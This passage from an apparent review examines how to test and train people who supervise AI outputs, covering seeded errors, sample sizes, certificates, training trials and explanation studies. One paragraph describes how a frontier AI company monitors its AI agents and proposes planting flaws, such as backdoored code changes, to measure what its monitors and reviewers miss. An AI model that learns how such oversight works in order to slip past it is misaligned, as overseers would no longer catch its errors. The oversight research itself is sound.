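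Another weakness is that the scores count only hits. Screeners also reject bags for oversized liquids or laptops that passengers should have taken out, and the system did not separate these rejections from false alarms. So the airport could not tell whether a screener with a high score was better at distinguishing threats from harmless items or just more willing to reject bags.

Baggage screeners at this airport searched for threats themselves and had no automatic explosives detector to supervise. To test the supervision of AI this way, a hospital would need to insert old scans on which the program made a known error, along with the program's original output. Otherwise the test would measure only how well radiologists read scans, not whether a wrong flag misleads them.

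### Simulator checks and forensic proficiency tests

Examiners regularly test airline pilots on engine failures and other emergencies in a simulator, and US reactor operators take a similar test every year. These tests cover both noticing a fault and responding to it. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that both professions also require recent practice. For example, a US airline pilot may not fly passengers without having made three take-offs and landings in that type of aircraft in the past 90 days.

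A study of 126 airline pilots, cited by Gan and Gan, provides some support for such rules. It found that recent flying predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flying experience did. This is a reason for a supervisor's certificate to expire, since a good result from five years ago may be weak evidence of present skill. But the study measured how well pilots fly by hand, so it does not show that passing a simulator test predicts who will notice a fault in the air.

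Forensic face examiners compare photographs, for example to decide whether a suspect is the person on a security camera. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) reports results from a European proficiency test with 20 pairs of photographs, 13 of the same person and seven of different people. Accuracy was measured as the chance that a participant would give a same-person pair a higher rating than a different-person pair, so guessing would score 50%. This measure accounts for both missed matches and false matches, and it does not depend on how readily a participant declares a match. Individual examiners scored 91.0%, laboratories working as teams 97.4% and novices 76.2%.

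The test clearly separates experts from novices as groups, but it measures one person's ability much less precisely. Even if an examiner correctly rejected all seven different-person pairs, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that their detection rate is at least 65%. Examiners also spent an average of 8.7 hours on the 20 pairs, far longer than a border guard or a radiologist could.

Other forensic tests are too easy to show differences in skill. According to *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (2019), the vast majority of participants score 100% on forensic proficiency exams, which aim to check basic competence. Non-examiners can take some of the fingerprint tests, and their answers are usually indistinguishable from the experts'.

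Proficiency tests can also show whether people know how far to trust their own judgement. Aggadi, Moreton and Busey (2026), in *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, reanalysed several sets of face comparisons. Some forensic scales reserve the phrase "strong support" for evidence at least 1,000 times more likely if the photographs show the same person than if they show different people. In one set of 20 pairs, the strongest evidence was only about 27 times more likely, yet 30 of the 57 examiners had chosen "strong support" for that pair. A supervisor who calls every doubt "certain" would similarly make it harder for a colleague to decide which challenges to investigate first.

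### How many errors a test needs

To show with 95% confidence that a supervisor catches at least 90% of failures, an examiner needs to test the supervisor on at least 29 failures. Someone who catches exactly 90% has about a 4.7% chance (0.9 to the power of 29) of catching 29 in a row, so a perfect score on 29 is enough, but a perfect score on 28 falls just short. The calculation assumes that the failures in the test are a fair sample of those the supervisor will face and that finding one does not make the next easier to find.

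If the system gets 2% of its outputs wrong, a supervisor would have to review about 1,450 ordinary cases to see 29 failures. Someone would also have to check all 1,450 independently to learn which were failures. An examiner who seeds errors knows the answers in advance and can choose how often the errors appear.

If a test allows no misses, even a good supervisor who catches 95% of failures would fail it about three times out of four. Allowing a few misses makes the test fairer, but the test must then be longer to meet the same standard of proof, as the table shows.

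| Misses allowed | Seeded errors needed | Ordinary cases needed at a 2% failure rate | Chance of passing if the supervisor catches 95% | Chance of passing if the supervisor catches 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 1,450 | 23% | 56% |
| 1 | 46 | 2,300 | 32% | 77% |
| 2 | 61 | 3,050 | 41% | 88% |

The examiner should also test commission and omission errors separately, because a radiologist may be good at rejecting false flags but poor at finding bleeds on unflagged scans. The Danish hospital's three months of data contain 203 false flags, which is plenty for a test, but only eight missed bleeds. At that rate, the hospital would need nearly 11 months to collect 29 missed bleeds. A provider that pooled errors from many hospitals could collect them much faster.

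A supervisor who rejected every output would also catch 29 out of 29 errors, so the test has to include sound outputs and count false alarms. By the same arithmetic, a supervisor who raises no false alarms on 59 sound outputs has shown, with 95% confidence, a false-alarm rate of no more than 5%. Measuring sensitivity (d′) precisely takes more cases. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 wrong and 100 sound cases would estimate a d′ of about 1.6 with a margin of roughly ±0.5. One test of that size could not reliably distinguish a supervisor with that d′ from one with a d′ of 2.0. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, because false alarms are rare, so adding sound cases helps narrow the margin.

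Gan and Gan also propose testing people with and without their automated aid, and scoring the aid alone on the same cases. In their model, if the person and the aid use independent evidence, the square of their combined d′ equals the sum of the squares of their separate d′ values. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.6 and an aid with a d′ of 2.5 should therefore reach about 3.0 together. If they reach only 2.6, the two may be missing the same errors, or the reviewer may be deferring to the aid. Some of the shortfall could also come from the aid, if it gives only a yes-or-no answer. An employer would still learn far more about automation bias from this comparison than from asking staff whether they are aware of it.

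System-level supervisors are harder to test because each test item requires more data. A radiologist can be tested on one scan at a time, but a single item for an engineer looking for drift might be three months of alert rates, with or without a gradual change hidden in them. Few organisations could prepare 29 such items, let alone find the time for an engineer to work through them.

### Why a pass may not carry over

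A new version of a model makes different errors, and the ones that remain may be harder to spot. The clearest evidence comes from *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026), which studied false matches from four commercial face recognition algorithms. Each of 801 untrained volunteers judged 12 pairs of photographs, nine of which showed different people whom an algorithm had mistaken for the same person.

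At a stricter security setting, a face-matching algorithm requires more similarity before declaring a match, so it makes fewer false matches, but the people it confuses look more alike. Volunteers recognised about 91% of the false matches typical of the least strict setting and 79% of those typical of the strictest, and their d′ fell from 1.81 to 1.24. An average volunteer with the same skill at comparing faces would therefore have met a 90% standard at the least strict setting and failed it at the strictest.

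At the strictest setting, d′ also varied with the algorithm that made the errors, from 1.06 to 1.44, although the algorithms were about equally accurate. Each algorithm contributed only three false matches at each setting, so some of this difference may be due to the particular faces. The evidence for an effect of the security setting is stronger because it comes from more pairs.

A certificate should therefore name the AI version and settings on which the holder passed, and lapse when either changes substantially. Retesting everyone after each minor update would be expensive, so an employer could first test a few experienced supervisors on the new version's known errors and retest the rest only if those scores fell. The tests would need to be similarly difficult for their scores to be compared. *Face identification proficiency test designed using item response theory* (Jeckeln, Hu and colleagues,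 2023) uses a statistical method that can help, because it estimates each question's difficulty separately from the ability of the person answering.

### Voluntary credentials

The best-known private certificates in AI governance do not test detection in this way. The Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) certificate, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, covers the basics of AI, the laws and standards that apply to it, and how to govern its development and use. The Advanced in AI Audit certificate, from the IT auditors' association ISACA, is for people who already hold a recognised audit qualification. It covers AI governance and risk, AI operations, and auditing tools and techniques.

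Both examinations are multiple-choice, and neither syllabus includes a practical test of detecting live failures. A question can describe a model whose accuracy is falling and ask what the auditor should do, but the candidate does not have to find the decline in a live system's records. The certificates may be useful for compliance officers and some system-level supervisors, who need to know what the rules require and how to plan an audit, but they are very weak evidence that someone can recognise a wrong output.

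A stricter certificate could fit within ISO/IEC 17024, the existing international standard for bodies that certify people. The standard requires a certification body to analyse the job, define the competence it demands and examine candidates fairly, validly and reliably against that definition. The body must also protect its impartiality, particularly if it sells training as well, and set conditions for recertification. But each scheme decides the content of its exam and the pass mark. A written exam is enough if the scheme defines competence as knowledge of AI law, but if the definition is catching a bleed detector's errors, the body would have to test whether candidates can catch them.

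### Checklists or experiments

Regulators face the same choice between checklists and experiments when they check whether an organisation's oversight complies with the law. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* finds serious difficulties with both.

A checklist is quick and familiar to auditors, but it is hard to know when one is complete. The item "The supervisor has received adequate training" could expand into dozens of items on skills, shift lengths and working conditions. Without concrete standards, an organisation can also defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible.

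Researchers could test supervisors by having them monitor a system for a set period and recording which errors they detect and correct. This requires expertise in psychology and study design that small companies rarely have. A result from one workplace may not apply to another, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the experiment after staff changes or software updates. Some duties also involve judgments with no clear right answer. Examiners can establish whether a scan shows a bleed, but people disagree about what makes a ranking of job applicants fair, and several common definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once.

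The paper suggests starting with a checklist and adding an experiment when the results are unclear. But a hospital with perfect training records would then never reach the experiment, even if its radiologists accepted every flag the AI raised. It would be better to choose some organisations for the experiment at random and others because an error there would do great harm, and to use the checklist for questions it can settle, such as whether the stop button works.

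### Objections to seeding

The most serious objection to seeding errors is that one could harm someone. If a false report of a brain bleed stayed in a patient's file, a surgeon might act on it. The Spanish guideline avoids this by seeding errors only in a test environment. Airports seed them during live work, but manage the risk by revealing the fictitious item immediately and making the screener check the bag again. A hospital could similarly use old scans under invented patient names and block the resulting reports from leaving the radiology department. There may be no safe way to seed an error in a moving vehicle, so supervisors of vehicles will have to be tested on recorded events.

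Seeding also takes time away from real cases. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied used a rate of 2.9%, which added little work, but at that rate a screener would need to see almost 3,500 bags to accumulate 100 projected items. That is feasible at an airport but much less so where people review few cases.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of AI agents' activity a week, of which people review about 50. It proposes planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and measuring the share that both the monitors and the human reviewers miss. Researchers have tested the monitors this way, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers.

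The proposed measure would be useful for judging the company's defences as a whole, but the company would learn little from it about the reviewers, because most of the flaws would never reach them. To test the reviewers, the company would have to plant flaws among the 50 records they read. A test with 29 flawed and 59 sound records would take nearly two weeks of their present capacity. That seems worthwhile given how much depends on these few people, though the company might prefer to hire more reviewers first.

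Supervisors may also learn to recognise test items. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners judged that 24% of projected images contained visible artefacts and 26% showed unrealistic scenes. People who recognise a test item can score well without being better at finding real threats. Using a system's real past errors as test items avoids most artefacts, and replacing the items regularly stops people from memorising them. Test designers can generate endless items by computer, but these can also contain clues. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) describes a pilot test with 40 items based on synthetic faces, in which readable text, accessories or image flaws could give the answer away. It recommends that an expert inspect every item before use.

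Even realistic test items can change how people work. Seeding errors makes them less rare, which should counteract the tendency to miss rare things. But Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no fictitious item. Partly for this reason, they recommend keeping covert tests with real objects.

Seeded errors can only represent failures that somebody has thought of. A radiologist who finds every planted calcium deposit may still miss a new kind of error that appears when the hospital replaces its scanner. Examiners can reduce this problem, though not eliminate it, by adding newly discovered failures to the test and by leaving some types out of training to see how people handle unfamiliar errors. The certificate should therefore state which kinds of failure the test covered.

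## Experiments on training supervisors

Rules that require training for supervisors are based on the assumption that it helps them catch failures. Researchers have tested this by training people and then giving them an automated aid that is sometimes wrong. Few trials include an untrained group and count both misses and false alarms, so there is better evidence on whether training changes behaviour than on whether it improves people's ability to tell the aid's errors from its correct outputs (their sensitivity).

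### Doctors who had taken a course in AI literacy

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues, based mainly at Lahore University of Management Sciences, tested whether wrong AI advice still misleads doctors who have studied AI's weaknesses. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

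Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. Reviewers scored each physician's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group the physician was in.

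Physicians with unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those with the altered set scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Using the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, reports that about 70% of each group used it.

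This course did not eliminate the effect of wrong advice, but the trial cannot show whether it reduced that effect, because every participant had taken the training. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or many more. Testing this would require four groups, with trained and untrained physicians each receiving either sound or faulty recommendations. A fifth group working without AI would show whether faulty advice made physicians perform worse than they would have alone.

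The comparison also can't show how often trained physicians rejected sound advice, which is a risk. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which physicians' diagnostic scores were 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. A course that only made those physicians more suspicious of the model would not have helped them.

### A warning at the moment of decision

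In their next trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a reliability score with a red, amber or green signal. The score was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

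The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, but signal detection theory suggests that they work differently. Because the benchmark figure is the same for every case, it can help physicians decide how suspicious to be in general but not which recommendations to suspect, so at most it improves their criterion. The coloured signal varies by case, so it can also raise sensitivity if it turns red more often for wrong recommendations than for sound ones.

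One reason a case-by-case cue might help physicians catch mistakes when a course did not is that it directs their checking to a few answers. A physician who has learned that language models make mistakes still has to find the mistake in a fluent, plausible answer. Checking everything takes time, and most checks find nothing. With a cue, the physician also doesn't have to remember a lesson from months ago.

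But the trial may overstate how well the signal works, because the researchers put the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations by hand, and there was no particular reason for the three other models to make the same ones. Models trained on similar text may well share their natural errors. If all of them mistook a rare disease for a common one, the signal would be green and the physician would have even more reason to accept the wrong answer.

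The trial also doesn't show that cues work better than courses, because it had no untrained group. It required every participant to have at least 10 hours of training with a language model, according to DecenTrialz's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a copy of the trial's registration. Perhaps physicians need some training before they can use the signal well.

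### How far professional experience protects

Skill at the task itself gives some protection against wrong suggestions. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), radiologists first rated 10 mammograms with correct suggestions, then 40 more, of which 12 came with wrong ones. The wrong suggestions misled very experienced radiologists less than they misled beginners. Moderately experienced radiologists rated only 25% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, barely better than the beginners' 20%.

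However, the beginners followed suggestions that overstated the suspicion of cancer significantly more than the other two groups did. The radiologists did not rate the same images without suggestions, so part of the gap between their scores with correct and incorrect suggestions reflects help from the correct ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which also gave the radiologists good reason to trust the system.

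A smaller experiment on brain scans did include unaided readings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI had wrongly marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without its help and 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers, the figures were 60% and 47%. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both times. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the lack of any change among the very experienced readers could be partly luck.

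*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found a strong protective effect of training level among 20 radiology residents who judged written breast-imaging cases. All of these studies compare people who already differed in experience, and experienced radiologists may differ in other ways, such as being more willing to contradict a machine.

Cases where the AI fails to raise an alarm may be a harder problem. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a radiology news report from AuntMinnie, describes a study in which the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested there was no cancer. The readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, and training radiologists to interpret tumours is of little use if they don't look at them.

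Most employers can't wait ten years for supervisors to gain experience, so they need to know what shorter training can achieve. In an interview with the radiological society RSNA, Dratsch suggested teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The mammogram experiment tested neither idea.

### Telling people about automation bias

Skitka (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested whether directly warning people about automation bias reduces it. Skitka's fuller report to NASA, *Automation*, describes 144 students who flew a simple simulated aircraft alone or in pairs. A computer aid told them when to respond to gauges and waypoints, but it failed to announce six events and gave six false instructions. The students could have detected these errors by checking the gauges and a map, which they knew were always accurate.

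Some students were told only that they could check the aid's instructions, and others that they must. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors, why people make them and how to prevent them. This group followed 43% of the false instructions, compared with 64% for those told they could check and 55% for those told they must. It missed as many events that the aid did not announce as the other groups did.

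Explaining the error therefore helped more than ordering people to check. Skitka also found no benefit from adding a second crew member or from displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction. The "Verify" result fits the difference between the two cues in the physicians' trial. The word appeared with both right and wrong instructions, so it did not show which ones to doubt.

The gain was probably more than a change of criterion, because anyone could settle the question by looking at the gauges and map. When accurate evidence is easy to reach, people who are more suspicious check it and get the right answer. A radiologist examining a faint shadow has no such evidence to check, so the same warning might simply make the radiologist reject more flags, both correct and incorrect.

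The warning also failed to prevent many errors, and it did not help with the unannounced events, where the students had no instruction to question. To notice these events, they would have had to watch the gauges throughout the flight, and a short explanation cannot make such sustained attention much easier.

### Meeting the machine's failures

Another approach is to let trainees experience the failures. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft and analysed the results of 23. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. All the students were warned that the aid could fail, and during practice half of them also encountered two faults that it did not announce.

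The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice this fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced such misses in training. The students who had experienced misses had also checked the system more often while no alarm was showing, making about 19 requests for information a minute, compared with 14 for the others.

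The difference had vanished by the next miss, which 22% of one group and 18% of the other failed to notice. The warned group seems to have learned from the first miss what the others had already learned in training. Experiencing failures in training is therefore most valuable where the first real failure could kill someone. If early mistakes are easy to see and do little harm, supervisors might learn as much on the job.

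At the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it. Their training did not affect whether they followed it. Bahner and colleagues summarise earlier work from the same laboratory that found the reverse pattern. Students who saw false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the system more closely when there was no alarm.

Showing radiologists a series of the bleed detector's false flags would therefore probably make them examine flags more carefully without improving their search of unmarked scans. A course would need examples of both false flags and missed bleeds. It is partly good news that the students doubted the function that had failed and kept trusting the one that had not, instead of checking everything more.

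Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), tested 88 engineering students on a later version of the simulation. The students had first passed a test of finding faults without the aid. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Two (4.5%) of the students who had seen one wrong diagnosis at the start followed this one, compared with nine (20.4%) of those for whom it was the first. The difference was statistically significant, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because so few students followed the wrong diagnosis.

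Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not looked at all the information they needed. The other five had looked at everything and still accepted the diagnosis, four of them apparently without taking in what they saw. Training people to open the right displays would help the six, but the other five had already done that, so a manager checking their logs would have found nothing wrong.

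Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, was more pessimistic, concluding that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is fair if "prevented" means eliminated, since every group in these experiments still made errors, but training did have an effect in the experiments by Skitka, Bahner and Reichenbach.

### Lessons on how AI works and where it fails

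Courses in AI literacy usually explain how models work and why they make mistakes, but this kind of tutorial can have opposite effects on different people. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) reports a study of 249 people that included a tutorial showing that the AI's advice could be wrong. Participants who had overrated their own ability came to rely on the AI more appropriately, but the tutorial could make reliance worse among those who had underrated themselves. An employer that looked only at the average result might miss the second group. Testing people first would show whether each person needs to trust the system more or less.

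*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few recent trials with an untrained comparison group. At a French school, 76 pupils aged 13 to 15 attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, where they practised writing prompts and judging answers. Two days later, these pupils and 40 others who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. The pupils did not know that half of these prompts left out important information and tended to produce poor answers.

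The trained pupils accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts and 74.4% of the good ones, compared with 66.7% and 79.2% among the untrained. If rejecting a poor prompt counts as a hit and rejecting a good one as a false alarm, these averages give a d′ of about 0.6 for the trained pupils and 0.4 for the untrained. The criterion was also lower for the trained pupils, at about 0.35 compared with 0.6, so the workshop made pupils more willing to reject prompts of both kinds and perhaps slightly better at telling good prompts from poor ones. The study found no statistically significant difference between the groups in how well they told them apart.

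Other results were more encouraging. When trained pupils accepted a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for untrained pupils, and their final answers were modestly better. Their judgements of the chatbot's answers also depended more on whether the prompt was good. But the school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, and 27 pupils who attended it missed the later session. Schoolchildren choosing prompts are also very different from radiologists checking flags.

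Clerc and colleagues also asked pupils about their trust in AI and their ability to monitor their own thinking. The answers did not reliably predict how the pupils used the chatbot or how well they did. An employer that evaluates a course by asking staff whether they now feel more critical of AI probably learns very little.

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) points the same way. In this study, 185 medical students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits, then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after consulting a chatbot. The chatbot made 65 students more accurate and 26 less accurate. Students in both groups reported being more influenced by it than the other students did, so they noticed the influence but couldn't reliably tell whether it had helped. Because every student heard the lecture, the study can't show whether the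 lecture made any difference.

More specific lessons describe the kinds of question a particular model gets wrong. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) tested whether such descriptions help people predict a language model's failures on exam questions from many subjects. People became better at predicting failures in 10 subjects and worse in 4, perhaps because some descriptions were harder to apply to an actual question. Someone told that the model struggles with problems that need several steps must still decide whether a given question is one of them.

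The study also argues for measuring what a lesson has taught by how well people predict the model's errors, rather than by how well person and model perform together. Joint performance can improve simply because people start accepting more of an accurate model's answers.

### Practice on examples

Worked examples have some of the best evidence, although much of it concerns a related skill, recognising AI-generated material. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) gave 32 US intelligence analysts a 30-minute lesson from an expert. The expert used 50 AI-generated images and 7 real ones to show typical flaws, such as malformed hands, plastic-looking skin, garbled text and impossible shadows, and warned the analysts against relying on any single sign.

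Each analyst judged 40 images before the lesson and another 40 afterwards. Half of the analysts saw the two sets in reverse order, so that an easier second set could not explain an improvement. Accuracy started at 72% and rose by 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4). Most of the gain came from real images, on which accuracy rose by 14 points, though the interval for that figure ran from less than 1 to almost 28.

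The analysts raised fewer false alarms without an offsetting fall in detection, so greater suspicion can't explain the improvement. Earlier lessons had often made people more suspicious of real images. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues that Kamali and colleagues describe, training raised accuracy on AI-generated faces by nearly 20 points and lowered it on real faces by 5. The participants probably still got better at telling the two apart, since the gain was much larger than the loss, but such training would do more harm than good in a job where nearly every image is real.

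All the analysts took the lesson, so some of the improvement could have come from having already judged 40 images. But the lesson's format seems to matter. Kamali and colleagues cite work by Bray and colleagues in which a written checklist of visual signs, without examples or feedback, produced no significant improvement. Similarly, people had trouble applying written descriptions of a language model's failures.

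Feedback also helps, at least while it continues. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants saw a human-written and an AI-generated text and had to say which was which. Those told after each attempt whether they were right scored 65.1%, compared with 55.4% for those who were not told. Since each pair contained one AI-generated text, a general suspicion of AI could not improve the score. These scores correspond to a d′ of about 0.5 with feedback and 0.2 without.

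Several people who got no feedback were consistently wrong, which suggests they had noticed a real difference between the texts but interpreted it backwards. Feedback soon corrected such mistakes. A supervisor who works alone for years without learning how each case turned out could develop a similarly mistaken rule and grow confident in it.

Caruso and colleagues' results suggest that feedback at work, where failures are rare, may also make supervisors slower to intervene. A training session can avoid this by including many failures, as long as someone then tells supervisors how much rarer failures are at work.

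Practising with the AI's help can also build skill at the underlying task. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, people who worked without AI in the final task were right 71.0% of the time if they had trained with it and 67.8% if they had not. Among people who had AI help in the final task, the figures were 81.3% and 75.5%. This is some reassurance that AI does not always erode skill. But the experiment did not measure how often participants caught the AI's errors, and people who learn from a system might also learn its mistakes.

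### Whether gains last and transfer

The trials give little evidence of how long any benefit lasts. The French pupils took their test two days after the workshop, and most of the other experiments tested people on the same day. In Reichenbach and colleagues' simulation, one early failure still made students check more thoroughly after two hours and 20 correct diagnoses. That is encouraging for a single shift, but a supervisor may go months between failures.

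Evidence from media literacy suggests that the benefits of training may fade. Kamali and colleagues cite a study by Guess and colleagues in which Facebook's tips for spotting false news improved Americans' ability to tell false headlines from true ones by 26.5%, but the effect did not persist. None of these trials compared different intervals between refresher sessions, so Waymo's six-month recertification and the yearly test for reactor operators are based on professional judgement.

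Transfer depends on what people have learned. The French pupils applied what the workshop taught to science problems they had not practised, so a general habit of questioning can carry over to a new task. Knowledge of particular failures seems to transfer less well. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, it did not carry over from one function to another within the same aid, so there is little reason to expect it to carry over to a different product.

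The best-supported course would therefore be short and specific. It would explain commission and omission errors, then have supervisors practise on the system's own correct and incorrect outputs, including missed and false alarms, with feedback on each. Supervisors would take it before they start work, and again when a new version changes the pattern of errors. The support for general AI literacy lessons is weaker, and a longer course is not obviously better. Physicians were still prone to error after the 20-hour course, while half an hour of examples measurably improved the analysts' judgement, though on a different task.

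An employer could test its own training course at almost no extra cost. Few organisations can train everyone in the same week, so a hospital could randomly choose which radiologists train first, then test both groups on the same mix of correct and incorrect AI outputs before the second group starts. Repeating the test six months later would show how much the first group had retained.

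## Experiments on giving supervisors explanations

Training teaches supervisors before they see an AI's output, whereas an explanation tool gives them extra information while they judge it. This could help them spot a mistake because the explanation may reveal the bad reasoning behind it. To test this, researchers show some people an AI's outputs alone and others the same outputs with explanations, then compare their decisions.

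The average accuracy of those decisions can be misleading. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and people without explanations accept 85% of its right answers and reject half of its wrong ones. They decide correctly in 81.5% of cases. If explanations lead them to accept every answer, their accuracy rises to 90%, but they no longer catch any errors.

### Explanations that make people agree more

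In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with experience of used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. Everyone received advice from the language model GPT-5.1, which was right on 75% of the listings. Half also saw written explanations of the advice, and they made about three more correct decisions per 100 than those who did not.

Most of this gain came from participants agreeing with the model more often. Those with explanations accepted 74.6% of the right advice, compared with 69.9% for those without. They overrode 37.7% of the wrong advice, compared with 40.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If overriding wrong advice counts as a hit, d′, which measures how well participants told wrong advice from right, rose only from about 0.27 to 0.35. The criterion (c) rose from 0.39 to 0.49, meaning that participants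 with explanations were less willing to override advice. Mishra and colleagues caution against reading the result as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

The researchers also showed half of the participants what the model had concluded from the photographs alone and from the car's specifications alone. This raised acceptance of correct advice by about five percentage points but reduced overrides of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. Behaviour changed only on listings where the two assessments agreed. Participants seem to have taken agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the listings so that the model was equally accurate whether or not the assessments agreed.

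Every group would have done better by always following the model, since even the best group made the right decision only 66.9% of the time. An organisation that looked only at average accuracy might conclude that its supervisors should never intervene.

More persuasive explanations do not seem to help either. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people predict whether someone earned more than a set income or whether a student would pass a course. They saw GPT-4o's prediction alone or with a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive rationale. Neutral rationales made people follow the predictions significantly more often, but no style improved accuracy. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers found that rationales increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, which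 suggests that people became worse at telling them apart.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested written rationales on a real screening task. Researchers at Harvard, MIT and the University of Washington had 228 evaluators screen 48 entries to a competition for social innovations. Some worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and some also saw its reasons. According to the D^3 Institute at Harvard, 72 of the evaluators were experts and 156 were community screeners, though the press has described them all as experienced.

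The researchers judged these decisions against those of an expert panel. Recommendations alone improved the evaluators' decisions, but recommendations with rationales did not. In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a trade-press report on a later version of the paper, Wright (2026) explains that the rationales made evaluators especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, so they rejected many more entries that the experts would have advanced. The researchers also found that rationales led to fewer "productive overrides", in which a person correctly goes against the AI.

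The overall rate of agreement would not have revealed the problem. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the consultancy Okoone, reports that evaluators agreed with the model roughly 75% of the time with or without rationales, compared with 54% for evaluators who had not seen its recommendations. It also reports that rationales reduced the opposite error, advancing entries that the experts would have rejected. In fraud detection, for example, where a needless investigation costs less than a missed fraud, this shift might be worthwhile. The benchmark is weaker than in a medical study, because the experts' preferences do not establish which innovations would have succeeded.

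Explanations can also make people more suspicious without making them more accurate. ScienceBlog's *AI Decision Explanations May Not Improve Human Oversight, Study Finds* describes an experiment by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which an AI inferred from online biographies whether people were teachers or professors. Some participants saw explanations that highlighted words related to gender, and others saw ones that highlighted words relevant to the job. The first group overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often, but their overrides were no more accurate. Neither kind of explanation improved accuracy compared with none.

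In signal detection terms, the choice of highlighted words shifted participants' criterion but left their sensitivity roughly unchanged. This is a particular problem for supervisors checking for unfairness. Participants who saw job-related words highlighted often assumed that the AI had no gender bias, so a company could make a biased system look fair by choosing which explanation to display.

### Heatmaps for factory workers and radiologists

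The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from a Siemens factory in Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) had 48 factory workers inspect images of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. Everyone saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and an AI's quality score for each board. Half also saw a heatmap showing where the AI detected possible defects.

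Workers with heatmaps accepted 98.6% of the AI's correct outputs and overruled 96.9% of its wrong ones. Workers without heatmaps accepted 93.5% and overruled 86.4%. Both kinds of error fell, so the workers had not merely become more trusting or more suspicious of the AI. Those with heatmaps took no longer, at about five seconds per image.

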